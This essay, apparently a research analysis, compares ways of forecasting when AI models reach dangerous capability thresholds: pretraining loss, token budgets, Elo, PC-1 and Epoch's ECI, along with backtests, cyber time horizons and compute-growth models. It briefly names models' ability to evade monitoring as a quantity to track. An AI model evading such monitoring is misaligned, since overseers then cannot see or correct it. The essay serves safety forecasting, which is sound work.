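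Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Its general-ability scores began rising faster in 2024, well before its losses began falling faster, so the two changes probably have different causes. Caputo and Ord both wrote in 2025, when pre-training seemed to have stalled, but OpenAI's 2026 figures show that the stall was temporary.

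These figures do not show whether the recent fall in loss came from more compute or from better methods. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the two effects.

### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve and objected that some models with nearly the same loss differ greatly in ability, which is a direct problem for using loss as an axis. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, lists the figures, which combine OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

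| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnet models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | as above | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | as above | 140 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, it rose only 10 points, although the loss fell by 0.028. If the second comparison gives the true effect of loss, the 0.002 drop explains less than one of the 22 points. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A straight line through the four OpenAI models even slopes slightly the wrong way, with higher scores at higher loss.

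凤凰网 notes that a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. A forecaster who used loss alone would also wrongly expect GPT-4.5 to be the more dangerous model.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers can easily make the measured loss worse without making the model weaker. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, gives an extreme case: a model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss on ordinary text but could be capable of almost anything else. Nobody has much reason to manipulate an internal research measure, but developers would if permission to train a larger model depended on it. A trend based on earlier losses that nobody had manipulated would then stop being a guide.

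The third objection is that a limit on loss would lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers possibly the more dangerous path. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. If developers made this shift, models at a given loss would be more capable than before, and a crossing level fitted before the limit would be too lax. Kaplan would track loss alongside the finished model's ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

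Pachocki also mentions other measurements in his proposal, so it does not depend on loss alone. He and Kaplan therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both think loss is worth publishing, but the figures Kaplan cites are strong evidence that it is not an adequate measure of a finished model's ability.

### Comparing losses across models and companies

Each company measures loss on its own code, so a loss of 0.80 at OpenAI is not equivalent to a loss of 0.80 at Anthropic. According to oaoage, only the slopes of the two curves can be compared. A forecaster can therefore fit a trend against loss within one company, but cannot put several companies' models on one axis until those companies all measure loss on the same text.

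Even within a company, a change of tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, can shift the curve. If a new tokenizer puts 10% more characters into each token, a model that predicts the text exactly as well as before spreads the same total loss over roughly 10% fewer tokens, and its loss per token rises, for example, from 0.90 to 0.99. That increase is larger than the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. OpenAI changed tokenizers with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published losses may not correct for it. If they do not, pre-training improved more between GPT-4 and GPT-4o than the curve shows. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the problem.

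Ord has also questioned the curve's shape, because the held-out sample is small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and because recent models train on more code, which could lower their loss on code without making them better in general. Ivanov's measurements partly ease the concern about code, since the results for open models were much the same on web text, code and a mixture of other material. Mowshowitz thinks a measurement artefact is possible but unlikely.

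### Progress at a fixed loss

Ivanov tried to measure how fast models improve when their loss stays the same. The sample consists of 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov ran the base model behind each one on text from after its training, corrected for the tokenizer, and fitted:

ECI = *a* + *b* × loss + *c* × release date

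The estimate of *c* is 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The frontier of open-weight reasoning models rose by 13.3 points a year, so progress at fixed loss was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). The equation explains 90% of the variation in scores. Ivanov measured each loss directly, which avoids the worst problem of fits against training compute, the need to estimate an undisclosed figure.

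Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading closed models, which is far from certain. Under a cap, developers would also move researchers and compute into post-training and longer reasoning, so progress at fixed loss might be faster than when they were improving everything at once.

Kaplan's examples suggest that closed models have improved faster at fixed loss. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to o3 in April 2025, the index rose at about 24 points a year. The three Sonnet models gained 10 points in eight months, or 15 a year, which is about as fast as Anthropic's whole trend before 2026. Anthropic's index differs from Epoch AI's, and these periods include the one-time jump from ordinary to reasoning models, which Ivanov's sample leaves out because it contains only reasoning models. Ivanov's lower figure is probably the better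 guide to steady progress after the jump, while Kaplan's higher ones show how fast the index can rise when developers find a new way to use the same base model.

The 52% warrants caution for two further reasons. First, its numerator comes from models of all sizes, while its denominator comes from record-setting models, which may have improved at a different rate at fixed loss. Second, *c* captures everything that changed with time except the loss, including how long the models reason before they answer, so it does not separate post-training from inference compute.

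### A score belongs to a model and a token budget

A larger token budget lets a model reason for longer, check its work and try again after a failure. In OpenAI's chart for o1, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from roughly 20% to 80%. If the capability threshold were 50%, the same model would be below or above it depending on the token budget the evaluator chose.

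AISI capped the budget at 2.5 million tokens per task in its cyber series so that it could measure time horizons and compare them across models. Without the cap, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. It estimates the horizon by fitting a logistic curve, which depends on the task lengths at which a model starts to fail. If the model succeeds at everything up to the longest task, which takes an expert 12 hours, a horizon of 20 hours fits the results about as well as one of 200. GPT-5.5 was close to this point even with the cap, and without it the model also solved the last of the six longest tasks on every attempt.

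AISI describes 2.5 million tokens as a relatively low limit. It allows up to 100 million on its cyber ranges, which simulate attacks on small company networks. It plots the average number of attack steps a model completes, out of 32 on the range called "The Last Ones", against the tokens spent. AISI found that performance would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. Recent models benefit disproportionately from larger budgets.

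That last finding affects the slope of a capped trend as well as its height. Suppose lifting the cap multiplies the time horizon of an early model by 1.5 and that of a model released 18 months later by 4 (both multipliers are invented). At AISI's capped doubling time of 4.7 months, the horizon doubles 3.8 times between the two releases. The growing benefit from extra tokens adds another 1.4 doublings, so the uncapped doubling time is 3.4 months. Whenever newer models make better use of a large budget, the capped trend is too shallow and its crossing date is too late for someone who can pay for more tokens.

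A token cap also does not hold the amount of reasoning constant, because an older model may stop working or begin to repeat itself long before reaching it. If newer models use more of the 2.5 million tokens, some of the measured progress is still progress in using inference compute. An evaluator can check this by reporting how many tokens each model used.

### How much comes from training and how much from longer reasoning

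Ord separates two effects of reinforcement learning. It improves the model's performance at a given length of reasoning, and it lets the model make productive use of much longer reasoning. Ord examined a comparison of a base model with an early reasoning model. The reasoning model scored noticeably higher at the same length, but its ability to use about 30 times as many tokens gave it a much larger boost.

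The same o1 charts allow a rough exchange rate. Over a 100-fold increase, inference compute raised the AIME score by about 60 points, while reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as much. In the middle of the range, where the curves are close to straight, this gives:

score ≈ *a* + 30 × log₁₀(inference compute) + 15 × log₁₀(reinforcement learning compute)

Suppose a new model has had ten times as much reinforcement learning as the last one and uses ten times as many tokens. It scores 45 points higher, but 30 of those points come from the longer reasoning, so the gain at a fixed token budget is only 15. Two evaluators could therefore test the same pair of models correctly and report trends that differ by a factor of three if only one of them fixed the budget.

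OpenAI's later results fit this pattern. By Ord's reading, o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, and o3 needed about three times as many to match GPT-5 on tests of coding and science. The first comparison is a partial check on the pattern, because OpenAI had shown that o3 used ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1. The second is weaker evidence, because Ord infers GPT-5's training from the pattern itself. Epoch AI's trend data cannot separate the effects of post-training and inference compute either because, as Epoch AI notes, developers increased inference compute, used more reinforcement learning and introduced written reasoning over the same few months.

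Ord concluded that improvement at a fixed length of reasoning was not enough to drive AI progress. AISI's later results are hard to reconcile with this. In under seven months, the best models on its cyber tasks went from a horizon of 16 minutes to reliably completing eight-hour tasks. Greater use of the available tokens may explain some of the increase, but a 30-fold rise under an unchanged token cap suggests that training also contributed substantially. Better pre-training, which Ord's split between reinforcement learning and inference leaves out, probably helped.

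Drawing on a 2021 study by Jones and estimates by Epoch AI, Ord also takes 1,000 times as much inference compute to be worth about 100 times as much pre-training compute. At that rate, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 100 million is like using a model trained with 12 times the compute. Such a model would arrive about 1.8 years later if training compute grows fourfold a year. The rate will vary by task, and no amount of inference makes up for knowledge the model lacks. Still, the choice of token budget can plausibly move a crossing date by as much as the choice between two axes.

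### Choosing a budget

Forecasters can deal with the budget in four ways, and each answers a different question.

| Method | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the token budget | How much better are newer models with the same allowance of text? | Understates current ability and probably the rate of progress |
| Fix the cost | What can someone with a given sum of money do? | Mixes ability with changes in price |
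| Plot a curve for each model | How does ability depend on spending? | Needs many more test runs |
| Report the best score at any budget | Has anyone been able to get this model over the threshold? | The budget differs between models, and a larger one might raise the score again |

A fixed token budget is the best choice for comparing models over several years, because older results stay usable. But it counts tokens from small and large models equally, although a large model may use ten times the compute per token.

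Fixing the cost corrects for that and is closer to an attacker's position. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, 2.5 million tokens cost $12.50 and 100 million cost $500, so AISI's cap corresponds to an attacker who gives up very early. But prices change for reasons unrelated to ability, such as cheaper chips or competition. If the price per token halves in a year, the same sum buys twice as many tokens, which alone adds about nine points on o1's AIME slope. Forecasters should count that increase when predicting what criminals can afford, but not when estimating how fast the models themselves are improving. An unreleased model has no market price, so the forecaster has to assume one.

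Curves of score against spending, such as AISI's for "The Last Ones", contain the information needed for the other three methods. They also let a forecaster find the budget at which each model reaches the capability threshold, plot those budgets against release date, and extrapolate to the date when the required budget falls below what a given attacker could pay. This works only for models that reach the threshold at some tested budget, so there may be very few data points. Testing is also expensive, because evaluators have to repeat long tasks many times to get a smooth curve.

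The best score at any budget suits a developer deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards now. It is only a lower bound on what the model can do, especially if the score is still rising at the largest budget tested. Its trend across models is hard to interpret because evaluators tend to allow newer models larger budgets, which accounts for some of the slope.

A forecaster can also publish two lines. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives a conservative forecast for unoptimised agents that use no additional inference compute, and a second forecast for agents with better tools, prompts and supporting software. The gap between the lines shows how much the crossing date depends on the effort of whoever runs the model. Measuring both kinds of score for several generations of models also shows whether the gap is growing.

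Whichever method the forecaster chooses, the capability threshold needs to specify a budget per attempt. An 80% time horizon of eight hours means a different level of danger at $12.50 per attempt than at $500, and a trend measured at the lower budget gives the crossing date only at that budget. Developers' safety frameworks mostly address what a determined user could achieve, so a trend measured under a budget cap has to be adjusted upwards before it is compared with their thresholds. The most direct adjustment is to test the two or three newest models at both budgets and add the measured gap to the trend line. If the gap is larger for the newest model, the forecaster should also allow for further growth.

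## Ranking models by order or by general capability

Unlike pretraining loss, a ranking is based on the finished model, after post-training. But ranking models by release order gives a very different axis from ranking them by general ability, measured on a broad range of tasks other than the dangerous one.

### Release order

To use release order, a forecaster numbers the record-setting models 1, 2, 3 and so on, and plots each one's score on the dangerous-capability test against its number. The fitted line might reach the capability threshold at the 20th model, for example. This method requires no compute figures or exact dates, but it spaces the models equally, however much time passed between releases. GPT-4 had the longest run of any model at the top of the ECI, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), while the record-setting reasoning models since late 2024 have arrived less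 than two months apart on average.

A plot by model order leaves out the time between releases, so a forecaster who wants a date has to add it back. Suppose each record-setting model scores two points more than the last, and the threshold is 20 points above the current best. The tenth record-setting model from now will reach it. That takes 20 months if a new one appears every two months and five years if one appears every six months, though the plot is the same in both cases.

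This works only while the gain per release stays constant, and developers can change that gain. If they start releasing three times as often, with a third of the improvement each time, the pace of progress stays the same. But a forecaster who multiplies the old gain per release by the new release rate will expect the threshold in a third of the time. Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, imagines a company that holds a very strong model back for six months. Releasing the model in one go raises the ranking by one place, while releasing 100 small upgrades along the way makes the same model look like the result of an unprecedented burst of progress. Lewis discusses ranks on the vertical axis, but the same problem arises on the horizontal one.

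Release order suits questions about releases, such as whether a company's next model or the one after it is likely to cross a threshold. It has no advantage over release date for estimating when the crossing will happen, because release dates also show the time between models.

### Three measures of general ability

Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare answers from two models and choose the better one. It turns their votes into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess:

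probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means users prefer the stronger model about 64% of the time, wherever the two models are on the scale.

The second measure comes from a table of benchmark scores with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns along which the models differ most:

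PC-1 = *w*₁ × score₁ + *w*₂ × score₂ + …

The first principal component, or PC-1, is a weighted sum of a model's benchmark scores. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work by Ruan and colleagues in which PC-1 accounted for about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores. PC-1 stops rising once models reach the maximum score on all its benchmarks, whereas Elo has no ceiling.

The ECI is built on an equation from educational testing. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope α:

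expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The equation has the same form as the Elo formula, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from the scores alone and assumes nothing about how capability relates to release date or compute. If ECI rises steadily with time, that trend therefore comes from the scores rather than from an assumption in the method. Models do not all need to have taken the same tests, but each needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

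These measures overlap but are not interchangeable. In Pimpale and colleagues' data, Elo and PC-1 share 74% of their variation. Phi-3-small and Gemma 2 27B both scored 45% on MMLU-Pro, but Gemma's Elo was 117 points higher, which implies users would prefer its answers about two-thirds of the time.

### The two-step method

The dangerous capability enters in a second step. The forecaster predicts general ability from the date, then predicts the dangerous-capability score from general ability:

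general ability = *c* × date + *d*

expected score = σ(*e* × general ability + *f*)

Here σ is the logistic function, and *c*, *d*, *e* and *f* are fitted numbers. Log training compute can replace the date. Pimpale and colleagues fit the straight line only to frontier models, but they fit the S-curve to every model because they expect ability and score to be related in the same way for frontier models as for others. Using every model helps in practice because there are few frontier models, and an S-curve through five points can take almost any steepness.

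For a crossing date, the forecaster runs the method backwards. With the ECI, the general ability at which a model should reach a score *p* is:

crossing level = *D* + (1 / α) × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Epoch AI illustrates the effect of slope with two benchmarks that are equally hard at the 50% mark, both with a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. A model should reach 80% on ARC-AGI at an ECI of 152 and on WeirdML at about 163. Epoch AI's trend line, which rises 14 points a year and reaches 165 in late August 2026, passes those levels in September 2025 and June 2026, nine months apart.

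The slope also determines how much an error in the first step matters. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. The trend line had reached about 168 by then. Six extra points can raise the expected score from 50% to 78% on a benchmark like ARC-AGI, but only to 62% on one like WeirdML.

A time horizon has no ceiling, so the fit is a straight line instead of an S-curve. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that their general scale accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with 62% for a typical single benchmark. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. At 14 points a year, that gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated directly from METR's tasks.

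### How the axes did in a backtest

The paper behind Apollo Research's forecasts, by Pimpale and colleagues, contains the most direct comparison of these axes. They took 38 models with published weights and their scores on six benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), BBH and MuSR (reasoning), MATH Level 5 (competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro. They sorted the models by release date and divided them into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next, then repeated this with one more group added each time (an expanding-window test), much as Epoch AI did with its curves. They measured error as the root mean square difference between predicted and actual scores, so 0.10 means about ten percentage points.

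They used an S-curve to predict each model's benchmark score from its known position on the axis. To keep the test fair, they left the predicted benchmark out of PC-1. They adjusted the compute figures for overtraining. PC-1 had the smallest error, 0.068, followed by Elo at 0.080, log compute at 0.102 and release date at 0.146.

They then tested complete forecasts and counted the error only for models on the frontier. This compares two inputs, each used directly or through a measure of general ability:

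| Route to the benchmark score | Error from log compute | Error from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, in one step | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Compute was clearly a better predictor than release date for known models, but release date did better in both two-step forecasts of the frontier, probably because the two tests contain different kinds of variation. The 38 models include small and large ones from the same month. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 72B, for example, came out within days of each other in September 2024 and scored 17% and 56% on MMLU-Pro. A method that uses only the date has to predict the same score for both, even though their training compute differs by a factor of more than 100.

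Keeping only frontier models removes most of the small models from the date series. The remaining variation is mainly change over time, and much of that comes from better methods, which release date captures but training compute misses. Gemma 2 2B, from mid-2024, used about a thirty-fifth of the compute of Llama 2 70B, from a year earlier, yet it scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro and had a higher Elo. A line fitted to the older models' scores against training compute would have badly underestimated it.

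The two columns are not fully comparable, however. Pimpale and colleagues count a model as part of the frontier if no model further left on the axis scores higher, so changing the axis changes which models they test. On MMLU-Pro, Phi-3-small is on the compute frontier because no model trained with less compute beat its 45%. It is not on the release-date frontier because Llama 3 70B had already scored 52%.

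There were also very few points. When the 38 models are ordered by release date, nine set a record on MMLU-Pro, but five of those are in the oldest group, which is used only for fitting. That leaves four models to test the date method on that benchmark. Some test windows covered only two months. The one-step errors of 0.119 and 0.125 are effectively a tie, and even the gap between 0.105 and 0.082 could disappear with a few different models.

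An outlier, Dolly v2 12B, may also have contributed to the worst result, compute through Elo. In the oldest group, it had the least compute and an Elo of 822, while every other model had at least 1,005. This makes the line of Elo against compute too steep. The line of Elo against date excludes Dolly because a better model had come out before it.

The best-supported finding is that a known measure of general ability predicts a benchmark score better than compute or date does. That comparison uses all the models in the test groups. The finding is most useful for an existing model that nobody has yet tested for the dangerous capability. For a future model, the forecaster still has to predict its general ability.

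### The forecasts for January 2026

The method that used release date and PC-1 had the smallest error, but Pimpale and colleagues used Elo for their real forecasts because nearly every frontier model had an Elo rating, while many lacked some of the benchmark scores needed to calculate PC-1. They used release date rather than training compute because developers no longer disclosed compute. They tested 17 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, and Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Each model worked through a simple agent, which is software that lets a model run commands and edit files. The forecast for optimised agents also uses the best published scores from other teams.

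Readers can retrace the forecast for the simple agent on SWE-bench Verified from the paper's data table. The record-setting models gain about 77 Elo points a year, which puts the frontier at about 1,400 in January 2026. An S-curve fitted to the scores reaches 50% at an Elo of about 1,388, with a slope parameter *e* of about 0.0125. The forecast is then σ(0.0125 × (1,400 − 1,388)), or 54%, which matches the published figure.

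The first step is sensitive to the dates assigned to models. The same table gives the tested versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo the dates of earlier versions, March 2022 and November 2023. With the dates in their own version names, January and April 2024, the line rises by about 190 Elo points a year and the SWE-bench forecast increases to almost 90%.

The SWE-bench forecast for optimised agents was 87%, about six points too high. Anthropic had reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which was among the highest scores in January. The forecast for simple agents was 54%, which was much too low. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 74% on the SWE-bench team's leaderboard for a minimal agent with only a command line.

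The two errors have a common element. In 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with Pimpale and colleagues' simple agent and 62% with the best public one, a gap of 29 points. They forecast a gap of 33 points for 2026, but the actual gap was about seven. Models had apparently learned to do much of what the elaborate agent software used to add. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their data almost entirely predated reasoning models and that their forecasts might be too conservative.

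Cybench is the closer stand-in for a dangerous capability. The forecasts for January 2026 were 55% for simple agents and 66% for optimised ones. Optimised agents were forecast to reach 90% in December 2026, with a 95% interval starting in April. Claude Mythos Preview had essentially saturated the benchmark by April, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The central forecast for reaching 90% was about eight months too late, and the true date was at or before the start of the interval. Either the forecast for January was already too low, or scores made almost a year of predicted progress in three months.

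For RE-Bench, which tests AI research tasks, the median predicted date for matching human experts was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. METR had supplied scores for only eight models. An interval that wide is reasonable with so little data, but it doesn't much help someone deciding when to have safeguards ready.

### Whether the steps on the scale are equal

An Elo rating has meaning only relative to the other models in the same pool. Pimpale and colleagues therefore read a forecast of 1,400 as a prediction of how a future model would perform against the models of their time. By the time such a model exists, newer models may have shifted all the ratings. To address this, the ECI fixes the scores of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and measures the rest relative to them. Adding new benchmarks can still shift the other scores slightly.

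Lewis's deeper objection is that equal steps on these scales need not be equal steps in ability. In the ECI, the logistic curve sets the size of each step. On a benchmark with a slope of one, a rise from 27% to 50% is worth one unit and a rise from 27% to 88% is worth three. Another curve would give different intervals, and the scores provide little reason to prefer one curve over the other. Lewis points out that when Ho, Denain and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at both ends, the line fitted about as well. On their scale, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is also possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, while many people had the impression that the earlier step was larger.

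Epoch AI says the ECI is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It also says that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI. Lewis accepts that the broad picture stays the same under a different curve. The ECI correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the same models, so replacing it with the ranking hardly changes the plot.

Unequal intervals matter less on the horizontal axis than on the vertical one. Suppose someone stretches the upper half of the ECI to twice its length. In that region, general ability now rises twice as fast with time, and the dangerous-capability score rises half as fast with general ability. The two changes cancel and the crossing date stays the same, but only if the fitted curves are free to bend. A forecaster who fits a straight line to general ability over time and a symmetrical S-curve to the dangerous-capability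 score against general ability assumes that both shapes are right in the same units. A backtest can check this assumption within the range of the data, but nothing can check it far beyond the best current model.

A change in the mix of benchmarks is harder to deal with. Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. The ECI may therefore have shifted towards what reasoning models do best, though Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. Such a shift might improve a forecast of hacking ability, which draws on the same skills, but it would worsen a forecast of knowledge about pathogens, because models could score higher on the ECI without having learned any more biology.

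### When a dangerous skill moves on its own

The two-step method assumes that models with the same general ability have about the same dangerous capability. In Pimpale and colleagues' data, GPT-4o mini and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet have similar Elo ratings, 1,274 and 1,284, but they scored 5% and 20% on Cybench and 8% and 33% on SWE-bench Verified. Ho, Denain and colleagues similarly found that their index underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified and overestimated Gemini 2.0 Flash. They consider this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code.

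Developers can also train for a skill directly. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said when it released GLM-5.3 in August 2026 that the model had the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. GLM-5.3 then became the strongest model with open weights on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. However, Z.ai calls these cyber capabilities "emergent" in the title of its announcement, which suggests that they came with better coding. If so, general ability would still have given some warning of them.

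That index, the Cyber ECI, allows a partial test of the assumption. As Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, the general ECI contains almost no cyber benchmarks, so Epoch AI adds 34 and fits all the benchmarks together. It then holds each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and recalculates every model's capability from its cyber scores alone. A model with a Cyber ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 is as good at hacking as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160.

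On an early version of the index, which used about 15 benchmarks, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. On Anthropic's own index of general ability, it was about five months ahead. The two indices have different tests and trend lines, but the comparison suggests that most of the jump in hacking was part of a general jump. A forecaster who knew the model's general ability, and not just its release date, would have expected much of it.

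The evidence on open models is mixed. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months on the general ECI. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at six to seven months on the Cyber ECI, which would make open models weaker at hacking than their general ability implies. But CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found the reverse for GLM-5.2. It judged the model to be similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cyber ability. These mismatches are two or three months, which is small compared with the eight-month error in the Cybench forecast.

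The Cyber ECI cannot show whether hacking is improving faster than general ability over the long run, because Epoch AI scales it to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. A forecaster can compare the two rates by using a measure with its own units, such as AISI's cyber time horizon. At 14 ECI points a year, AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months corresponds to 5.5 points per doubling, close to the five points per doubling that Epoch AI found for METR's software tasks. So until February 2026, hacking and software skill were rising at about the same rate relative to general ability.

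Neither comparison covers models built for a single field. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own domain. A model trained mainly on biology could therefore cross a biological threshold while still far to the left on a general-capability axis.

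## Whether a date trend assumes that investment keeps growing

A forecast that predicts dangerous capabilities from general ability usually starts by extrapolating general ability by release date. It therefore assumes, as a plain date trend does, that the past causes of progress will continue at the same pace. One of those causes is growing investment, which has helped AI developers multiply their computing power year after year. At some point they will run short of funds, chips or electricity. How much slower computing growth would affect the trend depends on whether better algorithms could make up for it or would slow down too.

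### What the straight line assumes

In the growth identity, the slope of a date trend is γ times the combined yearly growth of compute and algorithms. A forecaster who extends the line assumes that this product stays the same, but its parts can change. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold, effective compute grows 14-fold. The line still holds if compute growth falls to twofold and algorithmic improvement rises to sevenfold. So a date trend assumes either that compute keeps growing at its past rate or that something else makes up the difference.

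A date trend assumes that spending keeps growing. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At that rate, compute can grow fourfold a year only if spending roughly triples every year. A company that held its spending constant could still train new models, but its compute would grow by only about 30% a year.

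### A model in which algorithms slow down too

Whitfill and colleagues argued in November 2025 that a compute slowdown would also slow algorithmic progress, because developers need compute to test new ideas. Their model starts from the growth identity and adds an equation for research, which they take from the economist Charles Jones:

yearly improvement in *A* = *k* × *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

*A* is the algorithmic factor, *E* is the compute that a developer spends on experiments, and *k* is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments speed up progress, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

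growth rate of *A* = *k* × *E*^λ / *A*^β

More experiments raise this rate, and past progress lowers it, because developers have already found the easier ideas. If research compute grows steadily, the rate settles where the two effects cancel:

yearly growth of log *A* = (λ / β) × yearly growth of log *E*

Putting this into the growth identity, and assuming that research compute and training compute grow at the same rate, gives the main result:

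yearly gain in log *Y* = γ × (1 + λ / β) × yearly growth of log(research and training compute)

*Y* is again the time horizon. Both the horizon and OpenAI's research and training compute grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ / β at OpenAI. If compute grows fourfold a year, or 0.60 in log10 units, the model gives a yearly gain of 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) × 0.60 = 0.53, which matches what Kwa and colleagues found.

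Algorithmic progress would not slow immediately. Whitfill and colleagues say that the gap between its old pace and its new one halves within months when compute is growing quickly, and somewhat more slowly after a slowdown. If λ is 1, a value assumed for illustration, the gap halves in six months at fourfold growth and in a year at twofold growth. Developers also take time to train and release a model, so a date trend could still appear to hold for a year or more after compute growth had fallen.

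### How well the evidence supports it

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They measured the Llama models' horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred other horizons from benchmark scores. They then fitted 30 data points with one shared slope of log horizon against log compute and a separate constant for each combination of family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation that the constants did not explain (R² = 0.906). An R² of 1 would mean that each group's points lay on a straight line and that all the lines were parallel.

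The lines flattened at the top, which would mean that γ falls as compute grows. Part of the cause may be that Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same text, so the small models were much more overtrained than the large one. After Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this, the R² rose to 0.949. Some flattening remained, and a curve whose slope declines with compute fitted better, with an R² of 0.972.

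This test covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but only two model families. It also does not test the research equation, because models within a family share the same algorithms and so cannot show whether algorithmic progress would slow if research compute did. The claim that it would slow is the more contestable half of the argument, and the half that rules out compensation.

Recent data are a harder test for the model. METR's revised tasks gave a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, or a gain of 0.84 orders of magnitude a year. Compute would have had to grow about ninefold a year for the model to match that with the same coefficients. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew roughly fourfold a year, from the equivalent of about 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the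 end of 2025. Something other than compute growth must have steepened the trend, most likely reinforcement learning, which used little compute at first.

That episode shows that a new method can offset a compute slowdown for a while, but another may not arrive when needed. If the switch to reasoning models gave a one-time gain, the older relationship between compute and ability may return once developers have used up that gain.

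### The forecasts under OpenAI's 2025 plans

To turn the model into dates, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research and training compute since 2018 from its tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates. They had to guess which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how fully it used them. They took spending up to 2030 from OpenAI's own projections, reported in the press in September 2025, and then held spending growth at the rate projected for 2029–2030. They assumed that the number of FLOP a dollar buys would keep growing at the historical rate. On this path, compute grows at about its old pace until 2028 and then slows.

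A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than on the trend. The 2033 date is well outside the two-year interval that Kwa and colleagues gave for the same threshold, because an interval based on the scatter of past models does not account for a change in what drives the trend.

Delays grow with the difficulty of the threshold. If the slope changes once and then stays at its new value:

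delay = (original crossing date − start of slowdown) × (old slope / new slope − 1)

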